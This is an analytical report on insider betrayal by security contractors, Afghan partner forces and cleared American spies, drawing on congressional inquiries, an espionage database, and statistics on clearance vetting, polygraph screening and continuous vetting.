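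A US military investigation found that about 55 people died, including 22 fighters, while Afghan officials and humanitarian organisations counted around 90 civilian deaths. The Afghan president's spokesman blamed false information arising from a personal feud, but the American general who led the investigation rejected this explanation. An Afghan court sentenced Pink to death for supplying the false information, but the verdict was later overturned.

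The weapons and sketches are stronger evidence against the brother than the fact that he hosted Sadeq, who was his nephew. American soldiers had heard that the brother was trying to buy Sadeq a government post. He may have been helping the Taliban, looking after a relative or doing business with both sides. A US Army master sergeant stationed at Adraskan described two of EODT's notables as men who would "play both sides", which can be sensible for someone who must live among both after the contract ends.

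ArmorGroup dismissed the brother's guards after the raid, but the mine-clearing company kept them. One manager feared they would otherwise join Pink. The company replaced the dead guards with their brothers and accepted a third White brother as its supplier. A few weeks later, a manager noticed that the guards' vehicles had left the usual track just where someone had planted a bomb. He wondered whether they had known about the bomb but acknowledged it might be a coincidence. The company considered paying the third brother a monthly bonus if none of its staff were hurt, but managers said it never did. Such a bonus would have rewarded good protection but could also have paid him for calling off his own attacks.

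### How far the Shindand case generalises

The committee also reviewed more than 125 contracts and found weak vetting in many places. At a base in Jalalabad, 77 percent of the guards left within nine months, so any list of vetted names was soon out of date. In Panjshir province, the governor chose the guards himself and threatened to expel the American team if it used anyone else. In Konar province, an American commander dismissed every Afghan guard at his base as part of a counterintelligence operation. These weaknesses show how easily disloyal men could get in, but the committee did not estimate how many of the 26,000 guards betrayed their clients.

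Twelve Republican senators made a related objection in a statement attached to the inquiry, arguing that two detailed case studies from the same province could give the impression that private guards were useless. American troops were committed to Iraq at the time, so commanders had few alternatives. The senators also thought that jobs kept some local men from joining the insurgency, and that bringing in outsiders would have caused resentment. Managers at Shindand had similar concerns, and one said that guards from elsewhere would have been killed.

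In August 2010, President Hamid Karzai ordered most private security companies to disband. The committee knew of no plan to move their guards into the army, the police or other government jobs. Thousands of armed men therefore faced the end of their contracts with no promise of further work. According to the theory, this is when loyalty should be weakest.

### Protection money on the supply roads

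Protection payments were a bigger business on the roads. *Warlord, Inc.* (2010), a report by the majority staff of the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs, examined a $2.16 billion contract that covered more than 70 percent of the supplies going to American troops in the field. The military split the work among eight companies and made each responsible for protecting its own cargo. Most of the companies and their trucking subcontractors hired Afghan security firms, whose leaders were often warlords with private armies. A convoy of 300 trucks from Kabul to Kandahar typically travelled with 400 to 500 guards.

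The money could reach insurgents when the military paid a trucking company, the company paid a warlord for safe passage, and the warlord paid insurgents not to attack. Companies that refused to pay the warlords believed they were more likely to be attacked. Type Investigations' *Congressional Investigation Confirms US Funds Afghan Warlords* (2010) quotes a contractor who put the Taliban's price at $500 per truck from Kandahar to Herat and $50 from Kabul to Ghazni. At the higher rate, a convoy of 300 trucks would have brought the Taliban $150,000.

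The evidence is weakest for the last step, the payments from warlords to insurgents. Many contractors believed these payments were happening, and they mentioned Taliban extortion in emails and incident reports. But the House subcommittee's staff found no direct evidence of the payments, and several witnesses denied that convoy commanders made them. The staff considered the payments plausible because the Taliban extorted money from many other businesses. The evidence that warlords themselves ran a protection racket is stronger, since contractors openly described their own payments as extortion or bribes. The security company Compass told the Senate committee that a highway commander named Ruhullah had attacked its convoys to take over a fuel contract.

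Some people in this chain may not have been betraying the client. The trucking companies often had little choice, and several warned the military that their payments were funding the insurgency, but military officials did little about it. The supplies usually arrived, and American troops rarely had to help defend them. A warlord who paid the Taliban would have been both doing the job the client paid for and financing the client's enemy. Higher fees could have made this worse by giving him more to share with insurgents.

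The House staff recommended that the military contract directly with the security companies, so that it could see who was protecting its convoys. In June and July 2010, the US military set up two task forces, one to investigate misconduct by private guards and the other to trace contract money.

### An interpreter who gave away informants

Interpreters can do serious harm without weapons or followers. The National's *US military linguist sentenced to 23 years for leaking secrets to Hezbollah* reports that Mariam Taha Thompson, an American contract linguist with a top-secret clearance, joined a US special operations task force in Iraq in December 2019. By the time of her arrest in February 2020, she had given a Lebanese man the real names and photographs of at least ten informants. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon linguist who passed secrets to Hezbollah sentenced to 23 years*,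 she also passed on reports of what the informants had told the United States and information about at least 20 American targets.

Thompson had been talking to the man by video since 2017 and had become romantically interested in him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Department Linguist Sentenced to 23 Years in Prison* (2021). He told her that he had received a ring from Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah. Stars and Stripes' *Pentagon linguist sentenced to 23 years for exposing US sources in Iraq* (2021) reports that, according to prosecutors, she hoped he would marry her. She pleaded guilty in March 2021 and received a 23-year sentence that June.

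Pay explains her motive poorly, because a higher salary would not have given her what she wanted from the man. The relationship began more than two years before she joined the task force, so a check on her foreign contacts might have revealed it, but only if she admitted it or someone else knew. Investigators found a notable shift in her activity in her computer logs. Logs can show such a change even when the person has a valid clearance and no history of misconduct, but by then the informants may already be in danger.

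### Attacks by Afghan soldiers and police

Contract guards sometimes shot at the troops they worked alongside. In February 2010, a guard in Farah province fired on a patrol of US Marines, who shouted to identify themselves and set off signal flares. One Marine died. Other guards at the site told investigators they had received no weapons training, and Marines said guards often used drugs on duty. The Senate committee presented the case as a failure of training and supervision, and the shooting may have been a mistake rather than a betrayal.

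Afghan soldiers and police carried out most of the "green-on-blue" attacks, in which Afghan partners shot coalition troops. They worked for the Afghan state and were not contractors, although foreign governments paid much of the cost. We can therefore learn about grievance and vetting in paid partner forces from their attacks, but little about the effect of contracts.

The Long War Journal, a website that tracked the war, counted two such attacks in 2008, five in each of the next two years, 16 in 2011 and 44 in 2012. The 2012 attacks killed about 60 coalition troops, roughly 15 percent of all coalition deaths that year. That share rose partly because other deaths were falling. Official counts differ somewhat, and the coalition did not routinely announce attacks in which nobody died.

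In 2012, coalition officials attributed about one insider attack in ten to Taliban infiltrators and most of the others to personal grievances and disputes. That August, the coalition's commander, General John Allen, put the Taliban's share at about a quarter. His figure was higher largely because he also counted people whom the Taliban had coerced and attackers disguised as soldiers. The Taliban claimed responsibility for far more of the attacks, and Afghan officials blamed foreign intelligence services.

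The coalition and the Taliban each had an interest in the infiltration figure, because a low one made the coalition's vetting look better and a high one made the Taliban look stronger. Many attackers died or escaped, so investigators often could not question them. The categories also overlap, since an angry soldier might contact the Taliban only after deciding to attack, and investigators could count him as either aggrieved or recruited.

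Jeffrey Bordin's *A Crisis of Trust and Cultural Incompatibility* (2011), a study for the US Army, supports the grievance explanation. Afghan soldiers and police told him they resented night raids, civilian deaths and insults from American troops. But most people with such complaints never shot anyone, so the study is better evidence that anger was widespread than of why a few men killed.

The coalition responded by ordering troops to keep their weapons loaded and posting armed guards, called "guardian angels", to watch over meetings and training. It also temporarily restricted joint operations by small units in September 2012 and paused the training of new village police while it rechecked existing members. The Afghan army dismissed or detained hundreds of soldiers it suspected of links to insurgents.

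In 2013, the Long War Journal's count of attacks fell to 13. Coalition troop numbers dropped too, from about 130,000 at the start of 2012 to about 85,000 at the end of 2013. If attacks had fallen only in proportion to troop numbers, there would have been about 29. The countermeasures may explain some of the remaining drop, but contact between the two forces probably fell faster than troop numbers, because Afghan units took over most of the fighting and foreign advisers moved from small units to higher headquarters. Without a record of how many hours foreign and Afghan troops spent together, nobody can separate the effect of better protection from that of fewer opportunities to attack. The coalition also introduced its measures close together, so it is impossible to tell from the yearly counts whether vetting, armed guards or better treatment of Afghan soldiers helped most.

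## Espionage case files: how many spies were contractors, and why they spied

American spies, unlike many of the Afghans who attacked coalition troops, usually end up in court, which leaves a record of who employed them, what they received and how they explained themselves. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the US Defense Department founded in 1986 after a record year for spy arrests, keeps a database of them. Herbig (2017) used it in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* to compare 209 spies by when they began spying.

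### Who is in the database

The database covers American citizens convicted of espionage or attempted espionage. It also includes those against whom there was clear evidence but who defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and those charged as unregistered agents of a foreign government, if they gathered information for it. It excludes foreigners, so an Afghan guard who informed on an American base would not appear.

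Some of the 209 were not spies in the usual sense. Among those who began in the 1980s, 95 percent of cases involved classic espionage, passing protected defence information to a foreign government. Since 1990 the figure has been 78 percent, because prosecutors have brought more cases over leaks to the press, illegal exports and undeclared work for foreign governments. John Reece Roth, a retired physics professor and a subcontractor on drone research for the US Air Force, let graduate students from China and Iran work on the project after people had warned him that this was illegal. He received a four-year sentence.

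The database also includes infiltrators. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers and then directed him to look for a job with access to secrets, which he found at the State Department. Such cases are probably too few to change the totals much. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) concluded that very few people seek access to secrets intending to betray them, based on 150 spies in their earlier report, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001*.

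The information comes from press reports, court papers, biographies and other open sources, so it omits spies who were never caught. Herbig and Wiskoff add that nobody outside the government can tell how many cases remain classified, or how many spies the authorities identified but chose not to prosecute. A change in prosecution policy in the 1970s partly explains why the number of public cases tripled in the 1980s.

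Spies can also be discovered decades late, so the list of people who began after 1990 is probably less complete than the older lists. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, gave documents to an Israeli official from 1979 to 1985, but the FBI did not arrest him until 2008. Herbig found it heartening that the share who spied for five years or more fell from 37 percent among those who began before 1980 to 18 percent among those who began after 1989. But the second figure would leave out someone who began in 2005 and was still spying undetected in 2015.

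### How many were contractors

The table shows the kinds of jobs the spies held while spying. The last row is calculated from the others and leaves out people whose jobs were unknown or unrelated to their spying, such as a pizza parlour clerk and a truck driver.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spies | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Uniformed military | 34 | 35 | 16 |
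| Civil servants | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Contractors | 8 (12%) | 8 (11%) | 14 (21%) |
| Unrelated job or unknown | 11 | 15 | 22 |
| Contractors' share of those with a relevant job | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Contractors' share of known spies roughly doubled after the 1980s, even though fewer contractors began spying each year. Eight began in the 1980s, or 0.8 a year, and 14 began in the next 26 years, or about 0.5 a year. The share rose mainly because far fewer soldiers and sailors tried to spy. Many of those who tried in the 1980s were young enlisted men who failed quickly.

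Chance may also have played a part. Contractors made up 11 percent of all spies before 1990 and 21 percent afterwards, but a rise that large would occur about one time in ten even if their true share had stayed the same. The rise from 14 to 31 percent among people with relevant jobs is harder to attribute to chance, since one that large would occur only about one time in fifty.

Herbig thinks the increase probably reflects the government's heavy hiring of contractors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which also raised their share of security clearances. If that is right, more contractors spied because more of them had access to secrets, rather than because contractors became less loyal.

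Testing this requires the base rate of contractors among people with access. The rate of spying among contractors, relative to everyone else, is:

(contractor spies ÷ other spies) × (others' share of access ÷ contractors' share of access)

The known spies since 1990 include 14 contractors and 31 others with relevant jobs. If contractors held 20 percent of the access, a contractor would have been about 1.8 times as likely as anyone else with access to become a known spy ((14 ÷ 31) × (80 ÷ 20)). The next table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, which is wide because there are only 45 cases.

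| Contractors' share of access | Contractors expected among the 45 | Contractors' relative rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 | 2.6 | 1.4 to 4.8 |
| 20% | 9 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| 30% | 13 or 14 | 1.1 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| 40% | 18 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.3 |

Contractors are over-represented among the spies if they held less than 31 percent of the access, and under-represented if they held more. But with so few cases, the evidence would be convincing only if their share of the access was below about 20 percent or above about 46 percent. Between those figures, the data are consistent with contractors being as loyal as others with access.

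The answer also depends on which spies are counted. Counting all 67, including the truck driver, lowers the dividing line from 31 to 21 percent. If contractors held a quarter of the access, they would look riskier than others on the smaller count but safer on the full one.

Official figures on security clearances do not measure access well in these cases. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 29 held no clearance at the time, and the employment figures do not show how many of the 14 contractors were among them. A contractor can reach secrets without a clearance. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, who had no clearance, was a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed closed congressional hearings. His work included tearing up classified pages, and he took a pile of them home and offered them to the Soviets.

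The year of the clearance count also matters. The 14 contractors began spying at different times over 26 years, while contractors' share of clearances was growing. A count from the end of that period would overstate contractors' average share and so make them look more loyal as a group than they were.

### What the files give as motives

Herbig recorded every motive the sources suggested for each person and marked one as the main motive. Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause before the United States. Disgruntlement is resentment, usually about work. Ingratiation is the wish to please someone, such as a lover, a friend or the foreign officer who runs the spy.

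The table gives her counts as shares of people. The figure in brackets is the share for whom that motive was the only or main one.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% (44%) | 78% (64%) | 55% (37%) |
| Divided loyalties | 25% (22%) | 24% (18%) | 45% (36%) |
| Disgruntlement | 25% (18%) | 30% (7%) | 30% (15%) |
| Ingratiation | 9% (7%) | 16% (9%) | 33% (10%) |

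Her report's summary gives a much lower figure for money since 1990, 28 percent. That is money's share of all the motives she recorded, and many people had more than one. More than half of the recent spies still spied at least partly for money, but divided loyalties had become almost as common as money as a main motive.

Part of that change comes from the wider range of cases, since people who leak to the press or work for a foreign government often act for a cause. The motive figures also combine contractors with everyone else, so they can't show whether contractors spy for money more often than employees do. Nor can they show whether revenge, which Weiland and colleagues found among contractors who committed sabotage, is as common among contractors who spy.

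Of the 50 spies who began after 1989 and whose payment is known, 34 received no money, and none is known to have made $1 million. Those who went unpaid may still have wanted money. Across the whole period, the authorities stopped about half of the unpaid spies before they had passed anything on. Only about a quarter acted from ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for payment.

A buyer can also offer more than cash. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, was thinking of retiring and hoped to become a consultant. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly working for China, paid for Bergersen's trips to Las Vegas and promised to make him a partner in a new defence firm. Bergersen believed that the information he gave Kuo was going to Taiwan. Herbig lists money as his main motive, followed by his wish to please Kuo and to advance his career. Bergersen had little future pay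 to lose because he was close to retirement, and Kuo was offering him another source of income.

### Why the explanations are unreliable

Spies who have been caught have reason to claim they acted from love or conscience rather than greed, since they may hope for a shorter sentence. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime, but for some spies she has only what they claimed afterwards. She and her colleagues also had to judge from published accounts which motive mattered most, a judgment she calls subjective.

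Even a spy's honest account of his motive may be incomplete. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who became one of the best-paid spies in the database, first sold secrets to pay off $50,000 of debt. He later said that the money mattered less for what it could buy than as proof that he was not a failure.

Charney, a psychiatrist, reached a similar conclusion from clinical interviews with three convicted spies, Earl Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan. According to Herbig's summary, he argues that money is usually the surface motive and that the deeper one is an intolerable sense of having failed, especially in men. This would explain why someone with a decent salary might still spy. But three people is a very small sample, and feeling like a failure is a more sympathetic excuse than wanting money. Many people feel like failures and never betray anyone, so the theory doesn't fully explain why these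 three did.

In *Why Spy Now?*, an essay published by the CIA, Wilder (2017) attributes spying and leaking to a combination of three causes: a personality weakened by psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity or grandiosity; a personal crisis that destroys judgment; and an opportunity, which the internet has made much easier to find. She acknowledges that many people who never do anything wrong have some of these personality traits, but argues that spies lack the healthier traits that would keep them in check.

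Her theory is hard to test because the crisis may be a rage that nobody else notices, rather than something visible like a bankruptcy. An investigator who looks for hidden anger after an arrest will probably find it. The theory would be more convincing if psychologists could pick the spies out of a larger group without knowing who had spied.

Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter of the 150 spies had been through a crisis, such as a divorce, a death or a failed love affair, in the months before they decided to spy. The later report on 209 people gives no overall share, but lists individual problems in the six months before they began spying. Sixty-eight people reportedly had trouble with debt, 20 had marital problems and 20 had started an affair. The same person may be counted under several problems, and for many people the sources have no information.

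Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show that crises lead to spying. The rate of a quarter among spies would suggest a link if only a tenth of all people with access had a similar crisis in any given six months, but not if a quarter of them did. T. J. Thompson, whose interviews with spies Herbig also describes, offers a possible explanation for such a link, in which pressure builds over months until a small event, such as one more bill from a divorce lawyer, makes spying look like the way out. A client who saw only that last event would badly underestimate the cause.

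### Who made the first move

Of the 207 spies for whom the database records how they started, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Since 1990, 39 have volunteered and 27 have been recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of those 27, and friends and relatives recruited the other 11.

Recruits make up a much larger share of these cases than the 14 percent in the CERT files, probably because a spy, unlike an employee who pads invoices, needs someone to receive the secrets. Volunteers outnumber recruits, but recruits may do more harm. Herbig and Wiskoff found that all but one of the spies recruited by a foreign service passed information. Many volunteers walked into an embassy that the FBI was watching or made their offer to an undercover agent.

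### Spying after access has ended

Some people spied after losing access to classified information. Of the 62 spies in the database who had no clearance when they began, ten sold or gave away classified information they remembered, and two had kept documents. Another, Nathaniel Nicholson, passed Russian agents information that his father, an imprisoned CIA officer, remembered. These 13 people make up about 6 percent of the 209 spies in the database.

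One of those who kept documents was John Charlton, an engineer at the defence contractor Lockheed. He left the company in early 1989, unhappy with the retirement terms it had offered him, and took home classified papers on the navy's stealth and anti-submarine programmes. Several years later, in an FBI sting, he offered them for sale on five occasions for $100,000. He received a two-year sentence.

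Charlton no longer had a Lockheed salary to lose, but he was also angry about how his job had ended, so it's unclear how much each influenced him. Contractor figures based on the job someone holds while spying may miss people like him, who took the material as contractors and tried to sell it in retirement.

### Three contractors and no known sale

Benjamin Bishop, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, worked as a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii and had one of the highest levels of clearance. In June 2011, when he was 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference, and they became lovers. When she asked him for help with her research, he took classified documents home to prepare his answers, and told her about nuclear war plans, missile defence and early-warning radar. He also disguised her name as a man's on the form for declaring foreign contacts.

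Bishop pleaded guilty and was sentenced in September 2014 to seven years and three months. His lawyer said he had acted out of love and had not meant to harm the United States. The press called the affair a honey trap, but prosecutors never charged the student or published her name. Herbig lists Bishop as a volunteer, but "recruit" would be more accurate if the student was working for Chinese intelligence. The distinction between volunteers and recruits can therefore depend on facts that never become public.

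Edward Snowden gave newspapers thousands of documents about secret surveillance programmes, starting in June 2013. His motive, like Bishop's, is self-reported. But Snowden's conduct supports his account better than Bishop's does, because he gave the documents to people he knew would publish them, and publication destroys their value to a secret buyer. Wilder notes that most leakers receive no payment.

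Herbig's total of 67 recent spies does not include Snowden, the best-known contractor, though she discusses his case and notes him beside the other leakers. Adding him would barely change the contractors' share, which would be 15 of 68, or 22 percent. It would enormously increase the number of documents involved, which a count of people doesn't measure.

In the newest case, which is only an allegation, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a 42-year-old contractor, on 23 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with unlawfully transmitting national defence information. Hindustan Times' *FBI arrests Ian Brinksman, government contractor accused of leaking classified defense information* (2026) reports that he joined a US government agency in 2020 and moved in 2022 to a company that served the same agency. The arrest followed a referral from the CIA.

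Prosecutors allege that Brinksman looked up classified reports unrelated to his work and passed them to his girlfriend, who published a Substack newsletter. Prosecutors say her articles contained information that mirrored the reports at least five times in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). An FBI agent's affidavit cites database logs, phone records, emails and badge-swipe records. His public defender declined to comment, and no court had tested the evidence when the charge became public.

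Neither news report mentions any payment to Brinksman. If the allegations are true, he may have wanted to please his girlfriend, or may have shared her stated view that the public deserved to know. Coders working from these reports would have to choose between ingratiation and conviction as his motive, or record both. His employment is also hard to classify, because he would count as a contractor but had first gained the agency's trust as its employee.

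## What vetting and monitoring catch and miss

A contractor's employee in the United States normally has to pass a background check before he can open classified reports, as Brinksman could. Officials use this check to keep out people who might betray the government, and later checks to find employees who have become a risk since. Almost nobody they examine has betrayed anyone yet, so they look for debts, arrests, foreign ties and other signs they associate with betrayal.

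### How a contractor's employee gets a clearance

RAND divides the clearance process into six steps, beginning with a conditional job offer. An employer whose government contract requires access to secrets must sponsor the applicant. The applicant fills in a questionnaire about his jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and arrests, and gives his fingerprints if required. After an initial screening, the government may grant an interim clearance, which lets him start work before investigators have finished. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that carries out most of these investigations, completed about 91,200 interim decisions for contractors in fiscal year 2025 (DCSA, 2025).

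Investigators then check records and, if the level of access requires it, interview the applicant and people who know him. The deciding official, called an adjudicator, weighs the results under 13 guidelines. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. A problem under one guideline doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. For example, someone whose debts came from an illness may pass if he is paying them off. The sixth step is enrolment in continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks.

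A top secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, according to September 2026 figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site. That includes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A secret clearance takes 197 days.

The director of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office said that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors. The office's lawyers review the government's written reasons for refusing or revoking a contractor's clearance, and over the past year they had rejected 90 of 1,024 as factually or legally inaccurate. The high pass rate may mean that the checks are lax, but employers may also avoid sponsoring people who would fail, and people with something to hide may not apply.

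### Who reports to whom

The federal rule in eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* requires clearance holders and their employers to report certain events after vetting. A contractor's manager doesn't work for the client, so the manager's concerns have to reach the client through a formal report. The reporting routes in the table come from *NISPOM in 2026*, a guide for employers, and from Department of Defense guidance.

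| What someone notices | Who reports it | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own foreign travel | The employee | The employer's security officer |
| Debts, arrests or other adverse information about a cleared employee | The employer | The government agency overseeing the contractor's security, usually DCSA |
| A suspicious contact | The employer | The same agency |
| Espionage or sabotage | The employer | The nearest FBI field office, in writing |
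| A reportable event involving someone who has no clearance but holds a sensitive post | The person concerned | The government client, which advises on what to report |

A firm must still report adverse information about an employee after dismissing him. If the firm that dismissed its system administrator on a Friday had told its client that day, the client could have closed his accounts before the weekend.

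The government also needs to share information with employers. Legislation for fiscal year 2021 addressed a federal policy on sharing information about contractors' employees, but NISPPAC heard in March 2026 that the policy on insider threats was still unsigned. Contractors also worry about a new online portal where employees report problems directly to the government. One participant asked how an employer that never saw a report could warn the government site where the employee worked. DCSA had not answered when the committee published its minutes.

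### USIS and the Navy Yard gunman

Contractors also carry out many of the background checks. The largest of them, USIS, worked for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran most federal investigations before the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency took over. In January 2014, in a lawsuit that a former USIS manager had started, the Justice Department accused the company of skipping the required quality review on at least 665,000 cases, about 40 percent of those it sent to OPM between 2008 and 2012. The government alleged that USIS did this to meet revenue targets.

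USIS settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that it claimed OPM owed it, and no court found it liable. The accusation concerned missing reviews, so it doesn't show how many people wrongly received clearances. But it illustrates how a chain of contracts can weaken detection, because OPM wanted thorough files while USIS earned money by finishing them. In February 2014, OPM said only federal employees would do the final quality review.

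USIS had also done the 2007 background check on Aaron Alexis, then a Navy recruit. The file recorded that he had deflated a car's tyres but omitted that he had shot them. He received a secret clearance, which was still valid when he left the Navy and went to work for The Experts, a subcontractor that serviced Navy computers. On 16 September 2013 he used his valid pass to enter the Washington Navy Yard, where he killed 12 people.

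Less than six weeks earlier, on a job in Rhode Island, Alexis had told police that he heard voices and that people were following him with a microwave machine. His mother told The Experts that he had been paranoid before. The company withdrew his access, restored it two days later and did not tell the government. According to the Navy's investigation, managers considered the information rumour and worried about his privacy. The Navy concluded that he would have lost his access if the managers had reported it.

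In theory, an intermediary's managers may keep quiet to protect a contract, but the recorded reason in this case was privacy. A report from the company might not have stopped Alexis anyway. The Rhode Island police sent a report to the local naval base, and the base's police took no action. Alexis was delusional rather than disloyal, so his case is poor evidence about motives for betrayal. But a manager who suspected an employee of selling secrets would face the same choice about whether to tell the client.

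### The arithmetic of screening

The rarity of betrayal is a harder problem, and it remains even when files are complete and reports are prompt. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 people with access are betrayers, and that a test catches 80 percent of betrayers but wrongly flags 16 percent of everyone else. The test flags 1,606 people, of whom 8 are betrayers and 1,598 are loyal, so only about one in 201 flagged people is a betrayer.

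The general formula for the share of flagged people who are betrayers is:

(base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Here the share of flagged people who are betrayers is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.15984), or 0.5 percent. It is low mostly because betrayers are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were betrayers, the same test would flag 800 of them and 1,440 loyal people, so more than a third of those flagged would be betrayers. Screening should therefore work better in a guard force with many informers, as at Shindand, than in an office where almost everyone is loyal.

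The example of 10 spies among 10,000 people comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review focused on security screening. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a random spy would score as more suspicious than a random loyal person nine times out of ten. The council thought real polygraph screening was unlikely to be this accurate.

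An agency can reduce false alarms by requiring a more suspicious result before it flags anyone, but it then misses more spies.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal people flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Everyone flagged | 1,606 | 41 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |
| Spies among those who pass | 2 in 8,394 | 8 in 9,959 |

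The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9 percent of the time. A pass also provides little reassurance, because it lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

Spies may be much rarer than one in 1,000. The espionage database includes 67 people who began spying after 1989. Even if all of them were working at once among the 4.18 million people DCSA monitors, the test's sensitive setting would flag about 669,000 people, including 54 of the spies. Some spies have surely never been caught, but they would have to outnumber the known ones many times over to make the test efficient.

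Doctors often deal with false alarms by giving a more accurate test to everyone who tests positive on the first. If an agency gave its 1,606 suspects a second test just as accurate as the first, and the two tests made unrelated errors, about 262 people would fail both, including six spies. The agency could manage to investigate that many people. But a loyal person who failed the first test out of nerves would probably be nervous again. The National Research Council found no accurate follow-up test for the polygraph and no serious research on combining it with other methods.

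The evidence for the polygraph was also weak. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate accuracy tested whether people were lying about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, are vaguer. Spies can also practise controlling their responses, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to train them. The council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees, and that any agency that did use it should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

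### Whether financial trouble predicts betrayal

Debt seems a more sensible warning sign than a racing heart, because a person who urgently needs money may sell a secret for less. Debts and unpaid taxes are also the most common issue in appeals by contractors' employees. But if 98 percent of all cases end favourably, at most 200 people in 10,000 can be refused a clearance because of financial trouble. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had serious debts, at least 800 of them would still get or keep a clearance.

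Most people who are refused a clearance never get the access they would need to betray anyone, so nobody can check whether the adjudicators were right about them.

The figures on spies have the opposite problem because they give the chance that a spy has debts, while an adjudicator needs to know the chance that someone with debts is a spy. About a third of the 209 people in the espionage database reportedly had trouble with debt in the six months before they began spying. As with personal crises, the chance that someone with debt trouble is a spy depends on how common debt trouble is among everyone with access. The table again assumes 10 betrayers among 10,000 people and shows the results for different rates of debt trouble.

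| Share of all people with debt trouble | Chance that a person with debt trouble is a betrayer | Chance that anyone else is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 310 | 1 in 1,330 |
| 20% | 1 in 610 | 1 in 1,190 |
| 40% | 1 in 1,230 | 1 in 890 |

In the top row, debtors are about four times as likely as others to be betrayers, but more than 300 debtors would lose their jobs for each betrayer removed. In the bottom row, debtors are slightly less likely than others to be betrayers. A fair comparison would measure both groups' debt in the same way and over the same six months. Journalists and investigators search a spy's finances for a motive after his arrest, but nobody searches his loyal colleagues' finances as thoroughly. On the other hand, published sources may omit some spies' debts, and vetting may have kept out the people most deeply in debt.

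Debt is a reasonable cause for a closer look, especially when it is new or hidden, but by itself it is weak evidence of disloyalty.

### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years, so serious trouble soon after one check could go unnoticed until the next. Continuous vetting instead searches criminal, financial and other records automatically and sends alerts when something new appears. According to Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting clearance process still plagued by problems*, DCSA decides whether an alert is valid and worth pursuing, gathers the facts, and then either helps the person fix the problem or suspends or revokes the clearance.

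DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. Contractors' employees now update their questionnaire every five years instead, as Smith (2026) reports in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*. By the end of June, the government had enrolled 78 percent of its vetted workforce in continuous vetting, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of vetting reform. About a quarter of the people DCSA has enrolled are contractors' employees. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, puts their number at 948,000, while ClearanceJobs reports 984,000 from the same meeting.

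DCSA estimates that the system finds problems three years earlier than before in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. According to an earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's report, the system produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter, which would be about 450 a year among 10,000 people. Even if ten of those people were betrayers and each set off one alert, only about one alert in 45 would concern a betrayer.

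Most alerts appear to be minor. The Department of Homeland Security rated 92 percent of its recent alerts as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent as high, according to Jamison. These ratings don't show what investigations found, and a high-risk alert need not involve espionage. The department also reported handling more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, although it had listed only about 337,000 enrolments in March. At the government-wide rate, that many people would produce fewer than 4,000 new actionable alerts, so the department is probably counting much more than those.

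Better evidence would be a count of how many alerts led to a revoked clearance, a criminal case or nothing. When contractors asked in September 2026 which kinds of alerts DCSA was receiving and how long they took to resolve, the agency said it was still developing those measures. Older data are also unreliable. GAO, the audit office of Congress, checked seven agencies' figures for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting data were inaccurate or incomplete.

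Following up on alerts takes people as well as software. The number of cases waiting for investigators to resolve an alert tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. These delays can stop loyal employees from moving to new contracts and leave disloyal ones in place.

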